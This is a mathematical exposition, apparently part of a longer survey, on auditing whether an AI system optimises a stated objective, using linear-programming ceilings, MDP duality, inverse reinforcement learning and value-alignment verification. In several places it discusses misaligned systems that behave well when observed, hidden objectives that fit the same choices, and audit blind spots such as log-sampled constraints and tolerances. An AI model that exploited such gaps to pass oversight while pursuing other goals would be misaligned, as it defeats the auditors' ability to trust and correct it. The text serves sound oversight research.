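### When a near-optimal verdict means little

A system can also pass the test simply because it cannot affect the objective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises behavioural definitions of goal pursuit because they count every agent as pursuing any goal it cannot influence. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well at finding cheese as any mouse could. An LP-based audit would give the mouse a regret of zero and certify it as optimal.

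The test cannot distinguish between systems if every feasible plan would pass it. The auditor can detect this by minimising the stated objective over the same feasible set. For example, if every feasible plan earns a delivery system between 2,380 and 2,400 dollars in profit, they all pass with a tolerance of 100 dollars. The auditor can also check whether random choices would pass, since the worst plan may be one that nobody would choose.

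Even when the objective is demanding, the verdict covers only the behaviour the auditor observed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behavioural success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because a misaligned system may find it useful to behave well. Near-optimal choices may also fit other objectives, and the audit's tolerance for suboptimal choices leaves the system some room to pursue them.

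### Decisions over time

So far we have assumed that no choice affects later ones. When choices do affect later ones, the usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. If the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still matters must be part of the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random.

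With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward after $t$ steps counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. Multiplying the discounted total by $1-\gamma$ gives the normalised return, a weighted average of the rewards that is easier to interpret than the total.

The visit frequency $d(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with the same weights:

$$d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

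The frequencies add up to 1, and the normalised return is the sum of $r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$. With $\mu_0$ for the probabilities of the starting states, the best return is the value of the linear program

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad &\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\sum_a d(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\quad\text{for every }s',\\ &d(s,a)\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

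The equations require the visits to each state to match the arrivals, which come either from starting there or from an earlier step. The dual program has one variable $v(s)$ for each state:

$$\text{minimise }(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a.$$

At the optimum, $v(s)$ is the most that any policy can earn from state $s$ onwards, before multiplying by $1-\gamma$. The inequality requires a state's value to be at least the immediate reward of each action available there plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. *Bounding Procedures for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2011) traces this approach to papers by Manne in 1960 and d'Epenoux in 1963.

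In a simple example, a system starts in a state with two actions. Staying gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing. Leaving gives a reward of 0 and leads to a second state, which gives a reward of 3 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.5, a system that always stays has a normalised return of 1. A system that leaves at once has a return of 1.5, because the steps after the first carry half the total weight and each gives a reward of 3.

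Let $p$, $q$ and $w$ be the frequencies of staying, leaving and being in the second state. The constraints are

$$p+q=0.5+0.5p,\qquad w=0.5q+0.5w,$$

so $w=q$ and $p=1-2q$. The return is $p+3w=1+q$, and $q$ can be at most 0.5, so the best return is 1.5. To certify it, the auditor needs only the state values 3 and 6. In the first state, staying is worth $1+0.5\times 3=2.5$ and leaving $0+0.5\times 6=3$, neither of which exceeds 3. In the second state, the only action is worth $3+0.5\times 6=6$. The ceiling is $0.5\times 3=1.5$, and the system that always stays has a regret of 0.5.

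For a known, finite environment the program is exact. Every policy produces frequencies that satisfy the equations, and any frequencies that satisfy them come from a real policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$. For example, setting $p=q=w=1/3$ describes a system that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to leave, and its return is 4/3. There is no integrality gap because a system can leave with probability one half, whereas it could not do half a task. If the system cannot see the state, the upper bound still holds, but the system may be unable to reach it.

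A gap can also return when many such processes share a resource. *Achieving an $O(1/N)$ Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) considers $N$ processes that must stay within a common budget at every step. Requiring them to meet the budget only on average over time gives an LP bound at least as high as the true optimum. The title refers to a policy whose loss shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so when $N$ is large, the relaxation can lead to a nearly optimal policy that stays within the budget at every step.

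The verdict also depends on the discount factor. In the two-state example, leaving at once has a normalised return of $3\gamma$, so staying is better whenever $\gamma$ is below 1/3. A system that always stays may be maximising the rewards its developer described, but with less weight on the future than the auditor assumed. An auditor therefore can't test an objective such as "maximises long-term profit" until the discount factor is specified.

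### Environments too large to write out

A warehouse with 50 products and ten possible stock levels for each has $10^{50}$ states, far too many for a program with a variable for each one. The auditor can still get a ceiling from any function $v$ that satisfies the dual inequalities everywhere, even if $v$ does not give the best state values. *Bounds for Markov Decision Processes* (Desai, Farias and Moallemi, 2013) gives a short proof for costs, and the version for rewards is the same with the signs reversed. The inequalities require $v(s)$ to be at least the reward now plus the discounted expected value of the next state, whichever action is taken. Applying them $n$ times shows that $v(s)$ is at least the expected discounted reward over $n$ steps plus $\gamma^n$ times the expected value of the state reached. That last term tends to zero as $n$ grows, so $v(s)$ is at least the expected return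 of every policy starting from $s$.

In approximate linear programming, the auditor chooses a small number of functions of the state, called basis functions, and looks for a weighted sum of them that gives the lowest valid ceiling. Paul Schweitzer and Abraham Seidmann proposed this in 1985, and de Farias and Van Roy proved the first bounds on its error in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*. If the basis functions include the constant function, the normalised ceiling exceeds the true optimum by at most twice the largest error of the basis functions' best fit to the true state values. De Farias and Van Roy consider this guarantee too loose to be of much use in practice, and prove a more refined one for problems such as queues.

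The ceiling depends heavily on the choice of basis functions. With only the constant function, both states in the small example must have the same value. The second state requires this value to be at least 6, so the ceiling is 3, twice the true optimum. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (Fathi and Lee, 2026) presents a method that improves the basis step by step. It takes the current state values, calculates the best right-hand side of the dual inequality in each state, and uses the results as a new basis function. If both states start at 6, the new function is 4 in the first state and 6 in the second. These values already give a ceiling of 2, and weighted sums of the old and new functions include the exact values of 3 and 6. Fathi and Lee prove that the method converges to the true state values as long as the program includes every inequality.

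But the number of inequalities is still enormous, with one for every state and action. The common remedy is to impose only a random sample of them. Using a result by Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi, Fathi and Lee show that it is enough to sample

$$M\ge\frac{2}{\xi}\ln\frac1\delta+2K+\frac{2K}{\xi}\ln\frac2\xi$$

of them to be confident, with probability $1-\delta$, that the solution violates at most a fraction $\xi$ of all the inequalities, weighted by how likely each was to be sampled. Here $K$ is the number of basis functions, and the result assumes that the sampled program has a unique solution. With 47 basis functions, keeping violations to 1% with 95% confidence takes about 50,500 samples, whether there are a million states or $10^{50}$.

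A solution that satisfies 99% of the inequalities does not give a valid ceiling, though. Suppose an auditor of the always-staying system uses a constant function and samples inequalities from the system's own log. The log contains only the first state, because the system never went where the reward was higher, and a value of 2 satisfies both inequalities for that state. The resulting "ceiling" is 1, which is below the true optimum of 1.5, and the system appears to be exactly optimal.

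The size of the error depends on how often the best policy visits the states where violations occur. Multiplying each dual inequality by the best policy's visit frequency $d^*(s,a)$ and adding them up gives

$$\text{best return}\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)+\sum_{s,a}d^*(s,a)\,\eta(s,a),$$

where $\eta(s,a)$ is the amount by which $v$ violates the inequality for $s$ and $a$, or zero if it does not. In the example, the violation in the second state is 2 and the best policy spends half its weighted time there, so the corrected ceiling is $1+1=2$. The auditor does not normally know $d^*$, but anyone who can show that no violation exceeds some number can add that number to the ceiling and make it valid again.

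The theory of constraint sampling favours samples from the states that a good policy would visit. The error bound in de Farias and Van Roy's *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2004) requires a sampling distribution based on an optimal policy. They call this a major weakness because the optimal policy is what one is trying to find. *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that with any other distribution, the error grows with the mismatch between that distribution and the one based on an optimal policy, and that dropping inequalities can leave the program without a finite optimum. Fathi and Lee allow a wider range of distributions, but their error bound also has a factor for this mismatch.

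A sampled program is more useful for finding $L$. Its state values suggest a policy of taking whichever action they rate best, and the auditor can simulate that policy to see what it earns. This works even if the values violate some of the inequalities. In de Farias and Van Roy's *Approximate Dynamic Programming via Linear Programming*, a program with 47 variables and inequalities from 5,000 sampled states produced a policy for a network of eight queues. In a simulation of 50 million steps, the average number of waiting jobs was more than 10% lower under this policy than under the best of three standard rules. If an AI scheduler had followed one of those rules, this policy could have proved that the scheduler was not optimal.

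Simulation can also provide a ceiling. The auditor generates many possible futures and works out the best decisions for each with full knowledge of that future. The average result is a ceiling because foresight can only help, but it may be far too high. Someone who earns 1 for correctly guessing a coin toss can expect 0.5, while a clairvoyant always earns 1. Desai and colleagues describe a way to lower the ceiling by subtracting a penalty for foresight. The penalty averages zero for any policy that cannot see the future, so the ceiling remains valid. For the coin, the penalty is the actual payoff of a guess minus its expected payoff, which leaves the clairvoyant with exactly 0.5. In harder problems, a good penalty requires a good estimate of the state values. In *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020), Chen, Ma and colleagues repeatedly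 improve that estimate and obtain a confidence interval for the true optimum, which they use to judge simple policies and improve those with a large gap.

### Errors in the observed value

The value $V$ may be uncertain too. If the question is only how well a system did in 1,000 particular cases, the auditor can add up the results. Usually, though, the cases are a sample and the auditor wants to know the system's average performance in general. For $N$ independent cases with scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, guarantees with 95% confidence that the observed average is within

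$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2N}}$$

of the true one. For 1,000 cases this is about 0.043.

The auditor should use the less favourable end of this range for each verdict. Suppose the ceiling is 0.90, the observed average is 0.86 and the tolerance is 0.05. The observed shortfall of 0.04 is within the tolerance, but the true average could be as low as 0.817, a shortfall of 0.083, so the verdict is undecided. Certifying the system would take about 18,450 cases with the same average, enough to reduce the margin to 0.01. To prove that the system falls short, the auditor must instead add 0.043 to the observed average before comparing it with $L$. If $L$ comes from a simulation, it also needs a margin.

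When a system makes decisions over time, each step affects the next, so each whole run, rather than each step, counts as one independent case. Logs also have to end at some point, and ending them too early can favour the wrong system. In the two-state example, the first two steps contribute 0.75 to the normalised return of both the system that stays and the one that leaves, although their full returns are 1 and 1.5. If rewards are never negative, a log of $H$ steps omits at most $\gamma^H$ times the largest possible reward from the normalised return. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes 459 steps to bring this bound below 1% of the largest reward.

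The auditor may have to estimate the environment from the same logs. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, point out that putting estimated transition probabilities directly into the equations for visit frequencies can make the observed system's own behaviour infeasible. They therefore replace the equations with inequalities that allow for a small error. An auditor can do the same when calculating a ceiling, which makes the ceiling somewhat higher. Allowing for error cannot make up for missing data on actions the system never took. The log of a system that always stays contains no information about the second state, so the auditor has to learn from another source that the reward there is 3.

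## The set of objectives that would explain the same choices

The auditor can also start from the system's choices and look for the objectives that would make them optimal, rather than start from an objective and measure how well the system serves it. If the stated objective is not among those found, the system does not maximise it. Even if it is, the system may have a hidden objective, because many other objectives usually explain the same choices.

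Researchers in two fields worked on this problem at about the same time. In reinforcement learning, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

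$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action }a,$$

where $R$ lists the reward in each state, $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and $P_a$ contains the same probabilities when the system always takes action $a$. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of being in each state if the system continues with its policy. The condition therefore requires the policy to lead, from every state, to next states worth at least as much on average as those that any other action leads to. All these inequalities are linear in $R$. Ng and Russell's main difficulty was that a large set of reward functions satisfies them. They suggested choosing one that separates the observed policy from other policies as clearly as possible, which is a linear program.

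Ravindra Ahuja and James Orlin studied the inverse problem for linear programs in 2001. *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (Bulut and Ralphs, 2021) reports their conclusion that the inverse problem can be solved in polynomial time whenever the original problem can. Work on inverse problems usually starts from an estimate of the objective and looks for the closest objective that makes the observed choice optimal. In an audit, the natural estimate is the stated objective. Suppose the delivery system from the first example sends 600 express parcels and nothing else, although its stated objective values a standard parcel at 2 dollars and an express one at 3. If distance means the largest change in either price, the closest objective that makes this plan optimal values a standard parcel at 1.25 dollars and an express one at 3.75. The auditor can therefore report that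 any objective that explains the plan must differ from the stated one by at least 75 cents in at least one price.

### From a certificate to a set of objectives

The dual certificate provides a direct way to calculate the set. A plan $x$ is optimal for the weights $c$ exactly when some multipliers prove a ceiling equal to the plan's own value, so that the duality gap is zero:

$$M^Ty\ge c,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad b^Ty=c^Tx.$$

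The unknown is now $c$ rather than $x$, which is fixed at the observed plan. The conditions are still linear because $c$ and $y$ never multiply each other, so a single linear program can search for an objective and its certificate together.

Take the observed plan of 600 standard and 400 express parcels, and let $a$ and $b$ now be the values of one parcel of each kind. Both kinds are in use, so the charges on each must exactly equal its value. With $y_1$ for van space and $y_2$ for sorting time, this means that $y_1+y_2=a$ and $y_1+3y_2=b$, so

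$$y_1=\frac{3a-b}{2},\qquad y_2=\frac{b-a}{2}.$$

Multipliers cannot be negative, so $b$ lies between $a$ and $3a$. Comparing the plan with its neighbouring corners gave the same range. The certificate is more useful in larger problems, which may have too many corners to list.

Exact optimality can be too strict a requirement for real behaviour. If the system sends 500 standard and 300 express parcels, it has both van space and sorting time to spare. Some small change to the plan would then improve any linear objective that gives either kind of parcel a non-zero value, positive or negative. The only linear objective that explains the plan is therefore one that gives both kinds zero value. An auditor has to allow some tolerance for suboptimal plans to avoid concluding that a slightly careless system is indifferent to both.

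For decisions over time, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* derives the set from the linear program for visit frequencies. Let $d$ contain the observed frequencies. An objective $r$ belongs to the feasible reward set if there are state values $v$ such that

$$\begin{aligned}&(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)-\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d(s,a)\;\le\;\varepsilon,\\ &v(s)\;\ge\;r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a.\end{aligned}$$

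The second line makes the first term an upper bound on the return of every policy. The first line then limits the observed policy's regret to at most $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the objectives for which that policy is exactly optimal.

The tolerance has no meaning until the auditor fixes a scale for $r$. Dividing every reward by a thousand divides the regret by a thousand, so any objective would pass if its rewards were scaled down enough. In the paper's theory, the rewards are therefore non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

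In the two-state example, let the rewards be $a$ for staying, $b$ for leaving and $c$ for each step in the second state. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying forever has a normalised return of $a$, and leaving at once has a return of $(b+c)/2$. A system that always stays is therefore within the tolerance exactly when

$$a\;\ge\;\frac{b+c}{2}-\varepsilon.$$

The original rewards of 1, 0 and 3 become 0.25, 0 and 0.75 on the common scale, and the regret of 0.5 becomes 0.125. An auditor who allows less than 0.125 regret can exclude this objective. Staying is exactly optimal for 44% of objectives drawn uniformly from those whose three rewards add up to 1. With a tolerance of 0.125, 56% of objectives pass, and with a tolerance of 0.5, all of them do.

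### Objectives that no behaviour can exclude

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all equal, the condition holds even with no tolerance. In general, when every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies have the same return and are optimal, so constant rewards explain any behaviour. Amin and Singh point out that repeating the observations in other environments does not rule out constant rewards, since an indifferent system may act exactly as a system with a strong preference would. They add that a method guaranteed to recognise indifference would have to misidentify some systems that do have preferences.

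A linear programming solver that accepts any solution in the set may return a constant reward. Ng and Russell's preference for clear separation is one way to avoid this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* instead selects the objective that maximises the difference in return between the observed behaviour and a baseline policy known to be worse. Both rules pick an objective from the set for convenience, and neither provides evidence that the system has that objective.

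Rescaling is a less troubling source of ambiguity. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes their units, and adding the same number to all of them gives the system a fixed amount of reward that it cannot affect. Amin and Singh show that for rewards that depend only on the state, these are the only changes that leave behaviour the same in every possible environment. They therefore shift and scale every non-constant objective so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1 before comparing them.

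Within one environment, a larger family of changes has no effect. Choose any number $\phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward by

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\phi(s').$$

When the discounted rewards are summed, the potential terms from consecutive steps cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no policy can change it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this transformation, known as potential-based shaping, in 1999.

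One system earns 5 for each step it stays in the first state, nothing for leaving, and 9 for each step in the second state. Setting the second state's potential to −18 gives a system that still earns 5 for staying but earns 9 once for leaving and nothing afterwards. The original system is rewarded for being in the second state, and the new one for moving there. Both systems stay, because leaving at once has a normalised return of 4.5 in either case, compared with 5 for staying.

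Shaping also gives a complete description of the set. Every objective that explains a policy exactly consists of a set of potentials plus a penalty of zero or more on each action the policy never takes. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses this result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and a close counterpart holds for discounted rewards. The two-state example has two potentials and one penalty, on leaving. From the system's behaviour, we can therefore learn nothing about the potentials and only that the penalty is not negative.

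### Errors from a relaxation and from a short list of alternatives

The linear program for visit frequencies is exact when the auditor knows the environment, so the set it gives is exact too. This changes when the system chooses among indivisible options. In the three-task example, the agent has ten hours and does B and C, which take five hours each, while A would take six. Let $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$ be the unknown values of the tasks, none of them negative. Since A does not fit with either of the others, B and C together are the best choice exactly when

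$$r_A\le r_B+r_C.$$

An auditor who uses the plain relaxation gets a different condition. The certificate needs a price $y$ per hour. Task A, which the agent did not do, must not be worth more than its six hours, so $y\ge r_A/6$. Tasks B and C must each be worth at least their five hours, since otherwise the agent would do better to drop part of one. Together these require

$$\frac{r_A}{6}\;\le\;\frac{\min(r_B,r_C)}{5}.$$

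The true values of 60, 45 and 40 fail this test, because 10 is greater than 8. The agent made the best possible choice under these values, but the relaxation compares the agent with one that can do four fifths of a task.

If a choice is best among all the options in the relaxation, it is also best among the real ones, so an objective that passes the relaxed test does explain the choice. An objective that fails may still explain it. The relaxation therefore gives an inner approximation, a set that lies entirely within the true one. Of all the values that add up to 1, 75% make B and C optimal, but only 37.5% pass the relaxed test. The cut $x_A+x_B\le 1$ raises the share that passes to 53%, and adding $x_A+x_C\le 1$ raises it to the full 75%. Likewise, if an objective's relaxed regret is at most $\varepsilon$, so is its true regret.

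Comparing the observed choice with only a sample of alternatives leads to the opposite error, because it can accept objectives that don't explain the choice. Suppose the auditor checks only that B and C together are at least as good as B alone and C alone. Every objective with non-negative values passes, however much it values A. An objective that fails is ruled out, since a real alternative would have been better under it, but one that passes may still favour an alternative outside the sample. The objectives that pass form an outer approximation, which contains the true set and usually many other objectives.

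| Values of A, B and C | Are B and C really the best choice? | Plain relaxation | Comparison with B alone and C alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 40 | yes | pass | pass |
| 60, 45, 40 | yes | fail | pass |
| 90, 45, 40 | no | fail | pass |

An auditor can use both tests. An objective that passes the relaxed test is in the set, and one that fails against a real alternative is outside it. The others remain undecided until the auditor adds cuts or alternatives.

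Bulut and Ralphs describe an algorithm for choosing the alternatives. It first finds the best real plan under the estimated objective. If that plan beats the observed one, the algorithm adds the comparison to its list, moves to the closest objective that satisfies every comparison so far, and repeats. In one of their examples, the estimate gives the two variables weights of 2 and −1. The first comparison changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, where the largest change from the estimate is 1.5. The second changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, where the largest change is 1.6 and no plan beats the observed one. An auditor who stops early therefore has a lower limit on how far the stated objective is from any objective that explains the choice.

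If an environment is too large to write out and the auditor samples the inequalities on $v$ instead of imposing all of them, the audit errs by accepting too many objectives. For a system that always stays, a sample drawn from its log would contain only the inequality for staying, and the auditor would accept every possible value for $b$ and $c$.

### Choosing what the system faces

More data from the same environment may leave the set unchanged, because a system that always stays will go on staying. A change in the environment can reveal more. Suppose the second state now returns to the first after one step. A system that leaves whenever it can then alternates between the two states, and its normalised return is $(2b+c)/3$. If the system that always stayed in the original environment now leaves, the two observations together give

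$$\frac{b+c}{2}\;\le\;a\;\le\;\frac{2b+c}{3},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad c\le b.$$

The system values leaving at least as much as a step in the second state, which no observation of the original environment could have shown. The two objectives that shaping had made equivalent also lead to different choices in the new environment. If the reward is 0 for leaving and 9 for each step in the second state, alternating has a return of 3 and the system stays. If the reward is 9 for leaving and 0 afterwards, the return is 6 and the system leaves.

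The share of objectives that fit the system's choices falls from 44% to about 2%. If the system had stayed in the new environment too, the share would still have been 42%. The auditor does not know the result in advance, so a good test excludes many objectives whatever the system does. This test is poor by that standard, although it could be very informative.

Amin and Singh studied how much an experimenter can learn about a system's rewards by freely choosing the tests. Their strongest result assumes that the experimenter can design any transitions between $d$ states and sees the system's complete policy in each environment. The experimenter first finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards by pairing up the states and letting the system choose which of each pair to remain in. Each experiment halves the number of candidates. In the second stage, the system chooses in each remaining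 state between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If it takes a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state, the current state's reward is at most 0.5 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and the next gamble can offer a lower chance of the best state. The experimenter can test all the states at once, so a precision of $\epsilon$ requires only on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ experiments. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, about 27 experiments are enough.

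The guarantee excludes constant rewards. It also assumes that rewards depend only on the state, that the system always behaves optimally, and that it has the same objective in every test.

Most experimenters cannot redesign the world so freely. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated an experimenter who could only put up walls in a maze of 100 squares and had to estimate the reward of every square. One square gave the agent 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. With a single maze, the largest error was above 5 even for the best combination of maze and selection rule. In the repeated tests, a greedy method chose each new maze to exclude as many of the remaining objectives as possible in the worst case, which it approximated with random samples. After 25 mazes its largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy method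 reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

### Checking for one acceptable objective

An auditor may not need to know the system's objective exactly. The delivery firm, for example, has no reason to care whether the system values an express parcel at 1.5 or 2 times a standard one. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider and colleagues look for the shortest test that distinguishes systems that would behave acceptably from those that would not. They call a policy $\epsilon$-value aligned if its regret under the tester's objective is at most $\epsilon$ from every starting state.

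The feasible reward set is too large for this purpose. It includes indifference, and an indifferent system may behave well now and badly later. It also includes objectives with ties. If an express parcel is worth exactly three times a standard one, sending 600 standard and 400 express parcels is optimal, but so is sending only 600 express parcels. Brown and colleagues therefore use strict inequalities, which here require $a<b<3a$. Every plan that is optimal under such an objective is also optimal for profit.

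When the objective is a weighted sum of known features, the test is a table $\Delta$ with one row for each pair of an optimal and a suboptimal action in some state. Each row is the expected discounted features from taking the optimal action minus those from taking the suboptimal one, with the tester's optimal policy followed afterwards. A system with weights $w'$ passes if every entry of $\Delta w'$ is positive. Linear programming can remove rows that follow from others. In the delivery firm example, the other two comparisons already imply that the chosen plan must be better than sending nothing.

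The central theorem states that exact verification is possible if the system behaves optimally for some objective and this objective is a weighted sum of features that the tester also knows. The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask:

- One question is enough if the system can report its weights.
- With $k$ features, at most $k$ questions about the rewards of particular states are enough to calculate the weights.
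- Questions about the value of states and actions also work, but may require $k(d_{\max}+1)$ answers, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.
- The tester can also ask which of two courses of events the system prefers, and each answer then replaces a row of the table.

All of this requires truthful answers, which an auditor looking for a hidden objective cannot assume. Watching what the system does avoids that problem but gives a weaker result. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can verify exact alignment without further assumptions, because a policy that acts at random may choose correctly each time. If each check offers two actions, one of them right, such a policy would pass ten checks about once in a thousand attempts.

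A second theorem requires no reports from the system, only its complete policy in two environments that the tester designs, again using gambles between the best and worst states. Suppose the tester gives some state a reward of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first environment, the system should prefer staying there to a 55% chance of the best state. In the second, it should prefer a 65% chance of the best state to staying. If it passes both tests, its own reward for that state is between 0.55 and 0.65. The same two environments can test every other state at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of at most 0.05 in every reward changes the total return of any policy by at most 0.5. The system can therefore misjudge the difference in return between two policies by at most 1, so its regret in any environment with these states is at most 1, out of a possible total of 10. A higher discount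 factor would weaken the guarantee, so the tester has to design the test for the highest one that matters.

The check needs only two environments however many states there are, while Amin and Singh's method needs more as the number of states grows. It needs fewer because it tests a proposed set of rewards rather than searching for an unknown one. But the proof divides by the difference between the system's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero if the system is indifferent between all states, so the proof does not apply to such a system. An indifferent system could give the right answers in both environments and still do anything elsewhere.

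In one of Brown and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to cross an island to reach a goal worth 50, and it lost 1 for each ordinary square and 50 for each square of water. Two questions about preferred routes were enough to verify any agent that met the theorem's assumptions. In randomly generated grids, tests based on weights or preferences never passed a misaligned agent. Tests that only checked the agent's action in selected states sometimes did, although the best of them was nearly perfect.

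They also tried a driving simulation in which the tester's objective had to be inferred from answers about preferred manoeuvres. With simulated testers, the best tests classified every objective correctly, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. A pilot with human preferences reached 72% accuracy. The participants were the researchers themselves, who judged whether an objective was aligned by looking at the driving it produced, so some of the errors may be in their labels.

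### Several systems, none of them optimal

An auditor may be able to observe several versions of a system, or one system under different restrictions. If they all have the same objective, that objective must lie in each of their feasible reward sets. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* intersects these sets, with a separate tolerance for each demonstrator (observed policy). The demonstrators can all perform poorly, provided they do so in different ways.

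Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. The paper proves that it must shrink the set if the tolerance is below $\alpha/|Z|$, where $|Z|$ is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of the new one's weighted time spent outside them. If the earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its weighted time elsewhere, the tolerance has to be below 0.002. This limit is less strict than it looks, because the rewards add up to 1 over all pairs, so most are very small. A second theorem gives conditions under which demonstrators who are all far from optimal, but fail in different ways, together rule out every objective that would make the truly optimal policy much worse than the best policy for that objective.

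The researchers tested the method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, each of which moves an agent from one square to another. They measured error as the regret of the truly optimal policy under the recovered objective. They compared the results with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that fits one objective to all the data by assuming that better behaviour is more frequent. They averaged each figure over 20 random maps.

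| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible-set method | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to an audit because none of those 20 demonstrators performs well. The maximum-entropy method learns almost nothing from them, because it treats common behaviour as good behaviour and nearly all of them walk past any given portal. In the intersection, the one demonstrator that uses a portal can rule out objectives under which using it would be a mistake.

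A second experiment used arithmetic problems that require a chain of up to five calls to tools such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and made dummy calls in place of the others. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score responses, and measured how often it ranked a correct response above a nearly correct one. This win rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% that a constant score would achieve. This version treats the constraints only as penalties during training, and trains only on the states and actions in the data, so an objective's score does not prove whether it belongs to the set.

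The tolerances are the weak point for auditing, because the method takes them as given. If a tolerance is too small, the intersection may exclude the true objective, and if the tolerance is too large, the intersection rules out very few objectives. When the right values are unknown, the researchers suggest starting with generous ones and reducing them while watching how well the result performs. But an auditor who suspects a hidden objective has no reliable measure of performance. Separate tests of ability, like those Everitt and colleagues used, could estimate how much a system loses through incompetence.

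### What the inference costs

If the auditor has to learn how the environment works by sampling it, describing the whole set accurately can take an enormous amount of data. Metelli and colleagues consider tasks with $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions, and rewards between −1 and 1. The auditor may try any action in any state at any step and see where it leads. Even if the auditor already knows the system's policy, there are environments in which finding the set to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, requires on average at least

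$$\frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac12\ln\frac1\delta+\frac S5\right)$$

samples. The theorem applies when there are at least 9 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, and $\delta$ is at most 1/32. For a task with 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, a precision of 0.1 and $\delta=1/32$, the bound is about 17 million samples. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, it falls to about 1.7 million. Sampling every action equally often is close to the best possible strategy, so a cleverer choice of samples would not help much in the worst case. An auditor with a simulator can often afford this, and one who already knows the transition probabilities avoids the cost entirely.

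Extra assumptions about the objective can make errors in the environment model more serious. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and one action leads to state X with 50% probability while another does so with 51%, with both otherwise leading to state Y. A system that picks the second action must value X at least as much as Y. But an auditor who has estimated the second probability as 49% would infer the opposite. Metelli and colleagues prove that when rewards are restricted in this way, an arbitrarily small error can move the set by at least 1 on the scale from −1 to 1. Without the restriction, the system might simply have a reason to prefer the second action itself, and small errors change the set only slightly. Amin and Singh rely on the same restriction to identify an objective from a few experiments, which makes their result more fragile when the auditor does not control the environment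 precisely.

The auditor may also need many observations of the system itself. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, show that finding the whole set takes a number of observations that grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even when a small number of known features determines both the rewards and the transitions. The system's action in an unobserved state can change which objectives fit, and the features do not reveal that action. If the auditor already knows the policy, for example from reading the code, the number of further samples needed depends on the number of features and the length of the task, but not on the number of states.

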